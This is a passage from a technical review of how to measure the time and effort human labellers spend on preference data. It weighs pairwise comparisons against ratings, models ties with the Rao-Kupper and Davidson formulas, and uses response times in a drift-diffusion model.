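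A fixed limit that suits one task can distort the measurement of another. CH-Wang and colleagues' labellers averaged 419 seconds per comparison, so an upper limit of 420 seconds would probably have removed a large share of real work. The interquartile rule adapts to the task, but it tends to remove the slowest real items, which lowers the estimated labelling time. Capping is milder. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* replaced each person's most extreme times with that person's 5th or 95th percentile. This keeps every label in the average, though it still understates the time spent on items that really were slow.

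Lower limits on labelling time catch different problems. *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces* (2024) treats answers given in less than 5 seconds as accidental clicks. In the Czech study, people had skipped most of the items with times of up to 10 seconds. Skipping also takes time, so those seconds should count towards the total time, even if they are left out of the time per label.

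Speed is a poor test of care, however. Among the fastest 5% of participants in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 48% wrote at least one comment. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that when people answered the same controversial question several times, their unstable answers took longer than their stable ones. Removing quick answers would have removed some of the most reliable. Before analysing response times, *Beyond Labels* (2026) took the better approach of excluding anyone who failed a question with an obvious answer.

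### Asking how demanding the work is

Time per label doesn't capture mental effort, which affects how long people can work without a break and whether they come back the next day. In Henley and Piorkowski's study, the ten labellers found CAL less demanding than the spreadsheet, although they were no faster with it. They may have guessed that the researchers had built CAL, which could have made their ratings more favourable.

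The usual measure of mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s with six questions that people answer after a task. *Just Like This* (2026) describes two ways to score it. The raw score is the plain average of the six answers. For the weighted score, people also compare the six items in pairs, and the items they consider more important count for more. The two scores correlate closely, and recent studies more often use the raw one.

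Bologna and colleagues used an adapted version with six doctors, who judged answers on correctness, relevance and whether they mentioned risks. The doctors rated the whole answer in one condition and up to six of its sentences, one at a time, in the other. Afterwards they answered the six questions for each method on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Item | Question, in short | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
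|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding was it? | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed was the pace? | 3.83 | 3.50 |
| Performance | How successful were you? | 6.00 | 6.33 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated or stressed were you? | 2.50 | 1.50 |

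Judging an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for judging it as a whole. At the doctors' pay of $25 an hour, one doctor's judgment of an answer cost $3.19 instead of $1.66. The doctors found judging by sentence somewhat harder but less frustrating, and they felt slightly more successful.

It is better to report all six items than a single average score, which would hide the differences between labelling whole answers and labelling sentences on individual items. The performance item has to be reversed before averaging, because it is the only one where a high score is good. The overall scores are then 3.33 for whole answers and 3.39 for sentences, so the two appear almost equal.

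The extra time was worthwhile only for correctness, where agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement on risks was low with both methods. For correctness, Bologna and colleagues recommend rating only three sentences, since the results correlated strongly with those from six. They estimate that this would take about as long as rating the whole answer, but it may take longer because the doctor still has to read the whole answer for context.

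The comparison of times is fairly trustworthy because the doctors switched between the methods in blocks and judged many answers a second time with the other method. Slightly more of the sentence-by-sentence batches contained familiar answers, so familiarity, if anything, should have made that method look faster than it is.

The workload scores are much less certain. With six people, a three-point change in one person's score could shift the average by half a point. Small groups are common in this kind of study. For *onPanda* (2026), a tool for correcting model outputs, the workload scores were 3.1 out of 10 for the new tool and 5.4 and 6.8 for two older ones, but only three people answered. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) surveyed six people about four tasks, such as spotting fallacies and grading essays. Only the performance item differed significantly between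 tasks. Testing six independent items at the usual 5% threshold produces at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time.

Scores from different studies can't be compared directly either. The studies above used scales of 7, 9 or 10 points, while *Just Like This* used 0 to 100, with the performance question running from perfect to failed. More fundamentally, people answer from memory about a whole session, so their answers can't show which labelled items were tiring. People also have no common standard for what "demanding" means. The index works best when the same people rate two methods soon after using each.

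### Practice, fatigue and help that takes time

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) tested whether a better interface improves preference labels. Their 42 participants watched pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can and chose the better one. Each person labelled 105 pairs, plus ten repeats to check consistency. Half used a plain interface, and the other half used FARPLS, which added shortcuts to key moments such as collisions, charts of unusual features, and messages that praised consistent answers or suggested a break.

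Participants spent 39% longer labelling with FARPLS than with the plain interface (1,877 seconds against 1,350), and they gave the same answer to 89% of the repeats instead of 79%. If every label were a choice between two options and all inconsistency came from random slips, these figures would correspond to slips in about 6% of labels with FARPLS, half the 12% with the plain interface. Consistency doesn't prove that the answers were right, though, because the charts could also have led people to focus on the same features every time. The study tested all the additions together, so a simpler version with only the reminders might have worked as well.

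The time per pair fell during the session in both groups, and it fell faster with FARPLS. The 39% gap is therefore an average over a short session, and it might be smaller in a project that lasts weeks. But FARPLS also ordered the pairs, starting with clips that differed clearly. Times rose slightly at the end, and Lyu and colleagues suggest this was because the later pairs were harder. A project needs to show pairs in random order to separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of the pairs.

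When asked to rate how mentally challenging the task was from 1 to 7, the FARPLS group averaged 3.00 and the plain group 3.28. The difference was not significant, but that doesn't show that FARPLS added no effort. With only 21 people in each group and answers this varied, FARPLS could be anywhere from about 0.7 points more demanding to 1.2 points less. Confidence didn't differ significantly either, even though one group was clearly less consistent, so asking labellers how sure they are can't replace repeating items to check their consistency.

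Fatigue is harder to detect than practice because it can make people slow down or rush. Henley and Piorkowski noticed signs of it after about an hour. In the study of story pairs, a plot of each person's times in order showed that the fastest labeller, who was trained in rapid reading, kept a steady pace. But judgments can get worse even at a steady pace, and falling times can come from either practice or haste. Repeating items throughout the session helps to distinguish practice from haste, because people who speed up and stay consistent are probably learning, while those who speed up and contradict themselves are probably tired or bored.

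### How layout changes agreement

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, redesigned a labelling interface after interviewing six trained labellers at Google who had spent six months using it to pick the best of five summaries. The new interface was meant to be easier to read, and clicking on a word highlighted it everywhere in the article and summaries. Labelling took longer with the new interface, and agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement rose back to 0.52 in the last 100 items.

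The layout may not have caused the fall. The labellers were new to the interface, and their task had also changed: they now ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked. The partial recovery suggests that unfamiliarity was at least part of the cause. Teams that change their interface halfway through a project should therefore expect a temporary loss of both speed and agreement. Changing one thing at a time would help them identify the cause.

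The fastest layout may produce less accurate labels. In *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces*, people used three layouts to label tweets about disasters. They were fastest with the layout that highlighted key words, but slightly more accurate with the one that showed more context (58% against 55%, after the researchers excluded one unusually fast participant).

### Signs of a bad measurement

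The easiest check is to add up the logged times and compare the total with the hours people worked. If the log shows 15 hours and the timesheets show 30, the log is missing half the time. People may have spent some of it on breaks, but they may also have been rereading the guidelines or discussing difficult cases, which is part of the work. A second check is to calculate the mean with several cut-offs. In the five-label example, the mean is 164 seconds with a 30-minute cut-off and 55 seconds with a 7-minute one, so any conclusion based on the mean also depends on the cut-off.

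Patterns in the recorded times can also reveal problems. A cluster of times at exactly 600 seconds suggests that the software ended those sessions automatically. Someone who regularly finishes 400 words in 10 seconds would have to be reading 2,400 words a minute, about ten times the usual speed. If long answers take no longer than short ones, either people aren't reading them or the timer is measuring something other than labelling time.

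A mismatch between labellers' opinions of a tool and the log of their work is another warning sign. All six labellers in Gooding and colleagues' study wrote that the highlighting was useful, but one never highlighted a word. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool because they want to keep their jobs.

Large reductions in labelling time are most suspect when the way of measuring time has changed along with the labelling method. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a collection of labelled aerial images, records a mean of 136 minutes per scene in 2023 and 30 minutes in September 2026, a fall of 78% after the team adopted a new way of labelling. But the later figure leaves out any gap of more than five minutes between saves, and the scenes and the labellers' experience may also have differed. The researchers warn against reading the difference as a speed-up.

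## Choosing between comparisons and ratings

Researchers who have timed both comparisons and ratings disagree about which is faster. Some found that comparisons took half as long as ratings, and others found that they took longer. One reason is that a rating covers one output and a comparison covers two, so which form is faster can depend on whether time is measured per label, per output or for a whole set of outputs.

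### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers in each. They randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or compare pairs. In one task, workers either estimated the ages of people in photographs or picked the older of two people.

| Task | Time, ratings | Time, comparisons | Error, ratings | Error, comparisons |
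|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 181 s | 98 s | 17% | 6% |
| Ages of people | 70 s | 31 s | 17% | 13% |
| Distances between cities | 144 s | 84 s | 20% | 17% |
| Number of misspelled words | 525 s | 316 s | 42% | 40% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 134 s | 66 s | 29% | 20% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 342 s | 251 s | 42% | 44% |
| Relevance of search results | 185 s | 105 s | 35% | 31% |

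To make the errors comparable, the team turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive ratings was higher, and counted ties as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other.

Ratings took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as comparisons. In six of the seven tasks, people who compared items directly also made fewer mistakes than people whose ratings the team converted into comparisons. The difference in errors is more surprising, because two ratings should contain all the information in a comparison and more. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

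The times are harder to interpret because they are medians for the whole task, not for one label. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the same work, lists between 8 and 25 items per task. Both groups of workers saw the same items, but the comparison group saw them in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, a worker given ten photographs made either ten ratings or five comparisons. Each rating would then have taken 7.0 seconds and each comparison 6.2, a much smaller difference than the 70 and 31 seconds for the whole task.

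On the same assumption, a single comparison took longer than a single rating in five of the seven tasks, and 47% longer for taglines. Most of the saving would then come from asking half as many questions. If items instead appeared in several pairs, comparisons were also faster per label.

For many preference datasets, whole-task time is the right measure. A project that has two answers to each prompt and only has to identify the better one needs either one comparison or two ratings.

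### Weighing noise against time

Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower error of comparisons makes up for the smaller amount of information in each one. They assume that every item has a true quality. A rating is that quality plus a random error, whose typical size is σr. In a comparison, the labeller perceives the difference between two qualities plus a random error of typical size σc, and picks whichever item seems better. If a project spreads n labels evenly over d items, the average squared error in the estimated qualities is

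ratings: σr² × d / n

comparisons: b × σc² × d / n

Here b depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Comparisons are better when b × σc² is smaller than σr². The numbers of labels and items cancel out, so a small pilot can show which form to use in a large project. For this pilot, the 2014 version recommends collecting a few labels of both forms on items with known answers and measuring the noise in each.

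The theory gives only loose limits for b. The limits in the 2014 version guarantee that comparisons beat ratings only if comparisons have less than about a ninth of the noise of ratings. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the real threshold is much easier to meet. For a large number of labels on items of similar quality, b is about 0.8, so comparisons beat ratings even when they are slightly noisier.

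σc is the noise in a judgment about two items. If a person formed a separate impression of each item and then compared them, the judgment would include both errors, so σc² would be twice σr². That person would need about 57% more comparisons than ratings to reach the same accuracy. Comparisons therefore take fewer judgments than ratings only if people are better at judging differences than single items, as they seemed to be in most of the seven tasks. When items are far apart, b rises, because people pick the obvious winner nearly every time and their choices no longer show how large the gap is.

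The rule assumes equal numbers of labels. To compare equal hours of work instead, multiply each side by the time per label, tc for comparisons and tr for ratings. Comparisons then win when

b × σc² × tc < σr² × tr

As an invented example, suppose a rating takes 20 seconds and has a noise of 1.0, a comparison takes 30 seconds and has a noise of 0.8, and b is 0.8. The comparison side comes to 15.4 and the rating side to 20, so comparisons are the better choice even though each takes 50% longer. If comparisons also had a noise of 1.0, their side would come to 24 and ratings would be better.

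The choice also depends on whether a project needs the values themselves or only their order. Shah and colleagues estimated the true values for three of the tasks from the answers of five workers at a time. On misspelled words, ratings and comparisons recovered the values about equally well. But comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks. The rank correlation was 0.28 for comparisons and 0.13 for ratings on misspelled words, 0.55 and 0.09 on distances, and 0.51 and 0.30 on piano notes (1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation).

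The formula describes projects that judge the same items many times. Preference datasets usually contain thousands of prompts, with only a few judgments on each answer, and the reward model has to generalise from them. The formula is still a reasonable guide to whether comparisons or ratings make better use of an hour of work, but it can't predict how well the trained model will perform.

### Short clips and a simple scale

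In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result from Shah and colleagues. They asked 20 people to teach simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single video clips of one or two seconds as good or bad and 30 minutes picking the better of two such clips, in random order with a break between. On average, people gave 14.03 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute.

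A comparison therefore took 6.9 seconds, about 60% longer than a rating, which took 4.3. But each comparison covered two clips, so it took only 3.4 seconds per clip. In half an hour, a typical person would have rated about 420 clips or compared 260 pairs, which contain 520 clips.

Which method was faster also depended on the robot. For the running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, so ratings were faster even per clip. White and colleagues attributed this to pairs of clips that looked very similar. A labeller can quickly call two mediocre runs "bad", but has to look hard to say which is worse.

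The study allowed 30 minutes for each form, so it also compares how well the robots learned from equal amounts of human time. The running and swimming robots learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or better. This evidence is not strong, because only seven people took part for each of these robots and their results differed widely. People also found ratings less demanding than comparisons and felt they had done better with them, although they liked the two forms equally.

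This study used the simplest possible scale. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips on scales of two to eight levels, and the running robot learned better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. A longer scale would probably have slowed the ratings, so their speed advantage may not carry over to the scales that led to better learning.

### Reading once or twice

Reading can take up most of the time spent labelling text. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed eight people on ten questions of each form. Rating how well a caption described a picture took 10.2 seconds on average. Choosing the better of two captions for the same picture took 9.5 seconds, as did choosing between two different pictures with captions.

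Minni and colleagues describe comparisons as faster in their abstract, but they report no significant speed advantage in their results. One slow labeller accounts for most of the difference. Without that person, the averages are 9.0 seconds for ratings, 9.1 for comparisons of two captions of the same picture and 8.9 for comparisons involving two different pictures. Minni and colleagues note that a comparison requires about twice as much reading, so the decision itself must have been quicker.

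Labellers agreed more often on comparisons than on ratings. After the team converted ratings into comparisons, two labellers agreed on 85% of pairs, against 95% for direct comparisons between different pictures. The 95% overstates the advantage of comparisons because those pairs were easy, with an average gap of 2.57 points on a five-point scale. Captions for the same picture are a fairer test because they were only 1.16 points apart, and labellers still agreed on 90% of those pairs.

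A simple example shows how much reading matters. Suppose a prompt takes 10 seconds to read, each answer takes 30, and any decision takes 10. (These are invented figures.)

| What the labeller does | Reading | Deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates one answer | 40 s | 10 s | 50 s |
| Compares two answers | 70 s | 10 s | 80 s |
| Rates two answers on one page | 70 s | 20 s | 90 s |
| Rates two answers on separate pages | 80 s | 20 s | 100 s |

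Reporting time per label would make ratings look much faster than comparisons, at 50 seconds against 80. For the pair as a whole, the comparison takes the least time, but only by 10 seconds. The choice of form matters even less for longer answers, because reading takes up nearly all the time. Reading time also explains the result for web pages in the previous section.

Scoring can add much more than 10 seconds. *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a Meta model that separates individual sounds from a recording, reports that labellers took two minutes to rate outputs side by side and one minute to compare them without scoring them. If they listened to the same audio in both cases, they spent the extra minute deciding on scores.

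Paintings require no reading, so they clearly show the difference in decision time. Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, found that rating a painting took about 27 seconds and comparing two took about 11. Participants gave each painting two ratings, one for beauty and one for liking, which may explain part of the gap. The times come from five people, after the team dropped two who gave constant answers. The five agreed with each other less when comparing than when rating.

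The same paper shows why quick labels don't always save time. Bethi and colleagues trained one model on ratings and others on comparisons calculated from those ratings. For landscapes and other recognisable scenes, a model trained on comparisons needed at least seven per painting to come within 5–10% of the model trained on ratings. Each comparison of such scenes took 7.5 seconds, about a quarter of the 29 seconds needed for a rating, but seven comparisons would take 53 seconds, so labelling the dataset would have taken nearly twice as long as with ratings.

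This calculation combines the times of five people with artificial comparisons, so the factor of two is rough. The result for captions was more favourable to comparisons. Minni and colleagues trained one model on 12,485 ratings and another on the same number of comparisons, and the two ordered captions almost equally well. But these comparisons, too, were derived from averages of about four people's ratings, so they were probably cleaner than one person's choices would be.

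### How the number of pairs grows

A set of n outputs needs n ratings, but it contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The table assumes that every label takes 30 seconds.

| Outputs | Ratings | Pairs | Time for ratings | Time for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 9 | 36 | 4.5 minutes | 18 minutes |
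| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 25 minutes | 10.2 hours |

With equal times, comparing every pair is cheaper for two outputs, costs the same for three and is more expensive from four upwards. In general, the two forms cost the same when

n = 1 + 2 × tr / tc

If a comparison takes half as long as a rating, the break-even point between comparing every pair and rating each output once moves from three outputs to five. With 50 outputs, comparing every pair takes longer even if each comparison is very quick.

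*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected both ratings and comparisons from 15 specialists in Chinese painting. Five specialists judged the 50 paintings in each of three categories. They first rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day rest, the same specialists compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same qualities.

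Rating a painting and comparing a pair typically took similar amounts of time. Depending on the specialist, the median was 12 to 46 seconds for a painting and 21 to 28 seconds for a pair. But the ratings took about 7 hours in total and the comparisons about 108, because there were 12 times as many pairs as paintings and some pairs took much longer than the median. The 9,180 comparisons averaged about 42 seconds each.

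Comparisons took 101 hours longer than ratings but produced more agreement. On a scale where 1 means that all the specialists ranked the paintings identically, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The specialists had already seen every painting when they started comparing, which may have helped the comparisons, but they had reference paintings for each score, which should have helped the ratings.

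More raters would probably have produced a reliable ranking in less time. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly split the five specialists into two groups and correlated the groups' rankings. The average correlation was 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the effect of averaging more people's scores, gives a correlation of 2 × 0.757 / (1 + 0.757), or about 0.86, for ratings from ten specialists per category. Those ratings would take about 14 hours instead of 108. This estimate assumes that five more specialists would be as good as the first five, and averaging can't remove a bias that they all share.

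Fewer pairs might also have been enough. Zhao and colleagues checked their design using an AI model's judgments. A ranking from 612 pairs was almost identical to one from all 1,225, and the improvement from adding pairs had levelled off well before 612. A ranking model can order two outputs that nobody compared directly if each was compared with a third.

Accuracy then depends on which items people compare. If they compare A with B, B with C, C with D and so on, errors build up along the chain. Shah and colleagues show that the total error grows at least with the cube of the number of items. If people instead compare every item with one common reference item, the error grows only with the square. In three experiments with 140 workers each, the chain gave the worst estimates and comparing all possible pairs gave the best.

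Another way around the problem is to ask labellers to rank the answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but they then have to keep all the answers in mind, which is harder when the answers are long.

### Ratings with many criteria

Rating an answer can take much more work than clicking on a five-point scale. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. They either scored answers with a rubric, a list of 2 to 26 criteria each worth a certain number of points, or compared answers in pairs. Each lawyer switched between the two methods from one task to the next.

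An AI model wrote three answers for each task, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. Three answers can be scored individually or compared in three pairs, so both methods require three judgments per task. The median time was 4.73 minutes for a rubric score and 1.92 minutes for a comparison. At those speeds, a whole task would take about 14 minutes with the rubric and 6 with comparisons.

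Comparisons also matched the intended order of quality better than rubric scores did. Lawyers picked the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time (chance is 50%). When the team pooled all judgments on each task, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and only 0.150 for rubrics. The correlation for comparisons is so high because pooling cancels out individual mistakes. About 17 lawyers judged each kind of pair in a task, and if each is independently right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

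However, the excellent answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had the AI model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs again. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%, so they now preferred the supposedly weaker answer more often.

The team estimates that lawyers would pick the excellent answer about 57% of the time if length were equal. That is close to the rubric's 54.2%, though nobody has measured the rubric at equal length. The new versions may also have been better answers, since a longer legal analysis can cover more of the issues. The time saved is therefore better established than the gain in accuracy, though lawyers may have saved some of that time by judging by length instead of reading closely.

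Unlike a comparison, a rubric score also shows which criteria an answer failed. A team that needs this information should compare the cost of the rubric with the cost of a comparison plus an explanation.

Rating design explains much of the variation between these studies. The last column of the table shows the comparison time divided by two.

| Study | What people rated | One rating | One comparison | Comparison, per item |
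|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | A clip, as good or bad | 4.3 s | 6.9 s | 3.4 s |
| Minni and colleagues | A caption, from 1 to 5 | 10.2 s | 9.5 s | 4.8 s |
| Bethi and colleagues | A painting, on two scales from 1 to 10 | 27 s | 11 s | 5.4 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | A painting, on five scales from 1 to 5 | 12–46 s | 21–28 s | 10.5–14 s |
| Yang and colleagues | A legal answer, on up to 26 criteria | 284 s | 115 s | 58 s |

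Comparisons took longer per label than ratings when the rating was a single choice between good and bad. They were faster by the widest margins when the rating required several decisions. A claim that comparisons are faster than ratings therefore means little without a description of the rating.

### When the two forms contradict each other

Ratings and comparisons don't always produce the same preference, so the choice between them depends on more than cost. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2024), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same pairs of AI answers and found that they disagreed in about 60% of cases.

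The 60% disagreement rate is less alarming than it looks, because it almost certainly includes many pairs with equal ratings but a clear preference, or different ratings but no preference. If every label named a winner, even random labels would disagree only half the time. The HelpSteer2-Preference labellers showed the same pattern, and such a mismatch doesn't mean that either label is wrong.

Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons is real, though. Bansal and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to answers with more information but cared more about accuracy when they compared two answers. Seeing a second answer can reveal a mistake in the first. If one answer gives a medicine's daily limit as 4 grams and the other as 8, a labeller who sees both will notice the conflict and may look up the correct limit.

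The choice between comparisons and ratings also affects how good the trained model appears. In the same study, models trained on comparisons beat models trained on ratings when evaluators used comparisons, but not when evaluators used ratings. A project that trains and tests with the same form of feedback may therefore overestimate that form's value. It should test with both, or with the one closer to how people will use the model.

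### Which form to use

Comparisons are usually the better choice when a project has two or three outputs per prompt and only needs to know which is best. They are especially useful for qualities that people recognise but find hard to score. In the study of Chinese paintings, comparisons improved agreement more for artistic conception, the mood or idea a painting conveys, than for colour. They also avoid the common problem of people using the same rating scale differently. The specialists' average scores, for example, ranged from 2.3 to 3.65 out of 5.

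Ratings suit larger sets of outputs, where there are too many pairs to compare. They are also necessary when the project has to know whether an output is good enough, for example to decide whether a model is ready for release. They can be faster when the scale is simple, or when outputs are so similar that labellers struggle to choose between them and aren't allowed to call a tie.

Many projects can combine ratings and comparisons by rating every output once on a short scale, dropping the clearly bad ones, and comparing only those with similar ratings. If four of nine outputs end up close together at the top, this takes nine ratings and six comparisons instead of 36 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues combined them differently, taking the order of paintings from the comparisons and using paintings with consistent ratings to set the scale.

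A large project will learn more from a pilot than from any published labelling time. The same labellers should spend equal time on comparisons and ratings, in balanced order. The project can then check which set of labels better predicts careful expert judgments on new prompts. This test accounts for reading time, decision time and noise together, without requiring an estimate of b.

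## Allowing ties, and the cost of close pairs

A labeller who has to choose between two equally good answers may think for a long time and then pick one almost at random. An "equal" button spares the labeller that choice, but developers often throw the resulting ties away. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* gives the example of Llama 3, whose developers trained with DPO only on pairs that had a clearly better answer. If a fifth of all comparisons end in ties and the project discards them, labellers have to make 125 comparisons for every 100 usable labels.

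Work from 2026 suggests that ties are worth keeping because they can teach a model which features of an answer to ignore. It is much less clear whether collecting them takes little human effort.

### Adding ties to the Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow ties, because the two chances of winning always add up to 1. Two older statistical models add a tie as a third outcome. Both use the score gap, d = rA − rB, and a constant ν that sets how readily labellers call a tie.

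The Rao-Kupper model (1967) is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + ν × exp(−d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + ν × exp(d))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The Davidson model (1970) is

P(A wins) = 1 / D

P(B wins) = exp(−d) / D

P(tie) = 2ν × exp(−d/2) / D

where D = 1 + exp(−d) + 2ν × exp(−d/2). Setting ν to 1 in the Rao-Kupper model or to 0 in Davidson's removes ties and gives back Bradley-Terry.

Rao and Kupper assumed that people can't perceive small differences, so a labeller calls a tie whenever the perceived gap is below a threshold, log ν. Davidson wanted the tie option to leave the odds between A and B unchanged.

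The two answers about red wine on wool had scores of 1.2 and 0.4, a gap of 0.8. The table uses ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. With these values, equally good answers tie half the time.

| Outcome | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 69% | 43% | 36% |
| Tie | not allowed | 44% | 48% |
| B wins | 31% | 13% | 16% |

A project can estimate ν by including a few pairs of known equal quality in a pilot. Labellers should call a tie on (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) of these pairs under Rao-Kupper and on ν/(ν + 1) under Davidson. If they call ties on 20% of them, ν is 1.5 under Rao-Kupper and 0.25 under Davidson.

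The threshold for calling a tie can differ a lot between labellers. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) asked two AI models which pairs in a dataset of more than 160,000 were equally good. Llama 3 found 847 ties and Qwen2 found 3,553.

### Dropping ties or forcing a choice

Suppose many people judge the wool answers and the true gap is 0.8. The next table shows the gap a Bradley-Terry fit would give if the project dropped ties, or if it made labellers choose and they picked at random whenever they saw no difference.

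| Treatment of ties | If people follow Rao-Kupper | If people follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them and use the right formula | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Drop them | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| Force a choice | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Dropping ties does no harm under Davidson's model apart from the wasted labels, but under Rao-Kupper it makes the better answer look much better than it is. Forcing a choice makes the gap look too small under both. Liu, Ge and Zhu derived the size of this error for the Rao-Kupper model:

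estimated gap = d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²) × exp(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν × exp(−d))]

With ν = 3, the estimate is about 25% too low for the closest pairs and 12% too low for a gap of 4. The order of the answers stays the same, but the reward model understates how much better one answer is than the other. This matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward has to outweigh the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

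The coin flip is an assumption. A labeller who would have called a tie may still have a faint hunch, and if that hunch is better than chance, a forced choice captures useful information. The benefit of a tie option therefore depends on how labellers choose when they can't call a tie. Under the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3 and a pair of equal quality, estimating the gap as precisely as 100 labels with a tie option do would take about 113 forced choices if labellers follow their hunches and 200 if they flip coins.

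Forced choices are most harmful when labellers fall back on something irrelevant, such as length. The lawyers who compared legal answers favoured longer ones even when the shorter answer was meant to be better. Such errors are all biased in the same direction, so collecting more labels doesn't average them out.

The evidence that tie-aware formulas improve trained models is modest. Liu, Ge and Zhu subtracted their estimate of the error while training on an ordinary dataset without ties. A very small model's accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4% with the best of three values of ν. A larger model trained this way beat one trained with plain DPO in 55.8% of decided cases according to one AI judge and 53.7% according to another. When they trained directly on the AI-labelled ties, they had to raise the share of ties in the data, because the few it contained would have had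 almost no effect.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* tested ties in translation and summarisation. For translation, the researchers generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to plain DPO made the translations worse. With the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula, the translations were as good as those from DPO without ties, and the model drifted less from its starting point.

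Training without ties also made the model overconfident. On new tied pairs, it usually predicted a near-certain win for one translation. When the researchers used the Rao-Kupper formula to sort new pairs into clear preferences and ties, this model correctly classified 87% of the clear preferences but only 33% of the ties. A model trained on ties with the same formula correctly classified 75% of the clear preferences and 72% of the ties.

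### Why close pairs take longer to judge

Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person keeps a running tally of evidence. As they compare A and B, the tally drifts towards the option they prefer, while random noise pushes it back and forth. They decide when the tally reaches a fixed distance, a, in either direction. A strong preference gets it there quickly. With no preference, the tally wanders until noise carries it far enough.

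If v is the speed of the drift, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

When v is zero, the average decision time is a². The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula with a gap of 2av, so one model accounts for both the choices and the time they take. An equal pair takes about twice as long to decide as a pair with a gap of 4.

This applies only to the time spent deciding, and people who label text spend most of their time reading. To take invented figures, suppose a pair takes 70 seconds to read and an equal pair takes another 10 seconds to decide. A pair with a gap of 4 would take 4.8 seconds to decide, so the two labels would take 80 and 74.8 seconds, a difference of 7%. For pictures or short clips, which take little time to view, the difference could approach a factor of two.

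With long answers, then, close pairs are expensive mainly because labellers disagree about them. If each labeller has a 69% chance of picking the better answer, two labellers agree only 57% of the time. The project has to pay for more labellers per pair or discard more pairs, and either can cost far more than the few extra seconds a labeller spends deciding.

An "equal" button could shorten the slowest decisions by letting labellers stop when further comparison isn't favouring either response. It could also lengthen them if labellers feel they have to rule out every difference before pressing it.

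### What response time adds to a choice

If 20 people out of 20 prefer A to B, and 20 out of 20 prefer C to D, the choices can't show which preference is stronger. Response times can. Under the drift-diffusion model, a preference that people reach in 3 seconds is about twice as strong as one that takes the same people 6. More generally,

v / a = average choice / average decision time

where a choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B. The software records the time anyway, so this information adds nothing to the labelling bill.

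*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this relation to find the best of a set of options. The method's budget is human time instead of a number of labels, so each question uses up as much of it as the person takes to answer. In simulations based on three real datasets, the method picked the wrong option significantly less often when it used response times as well as choices.

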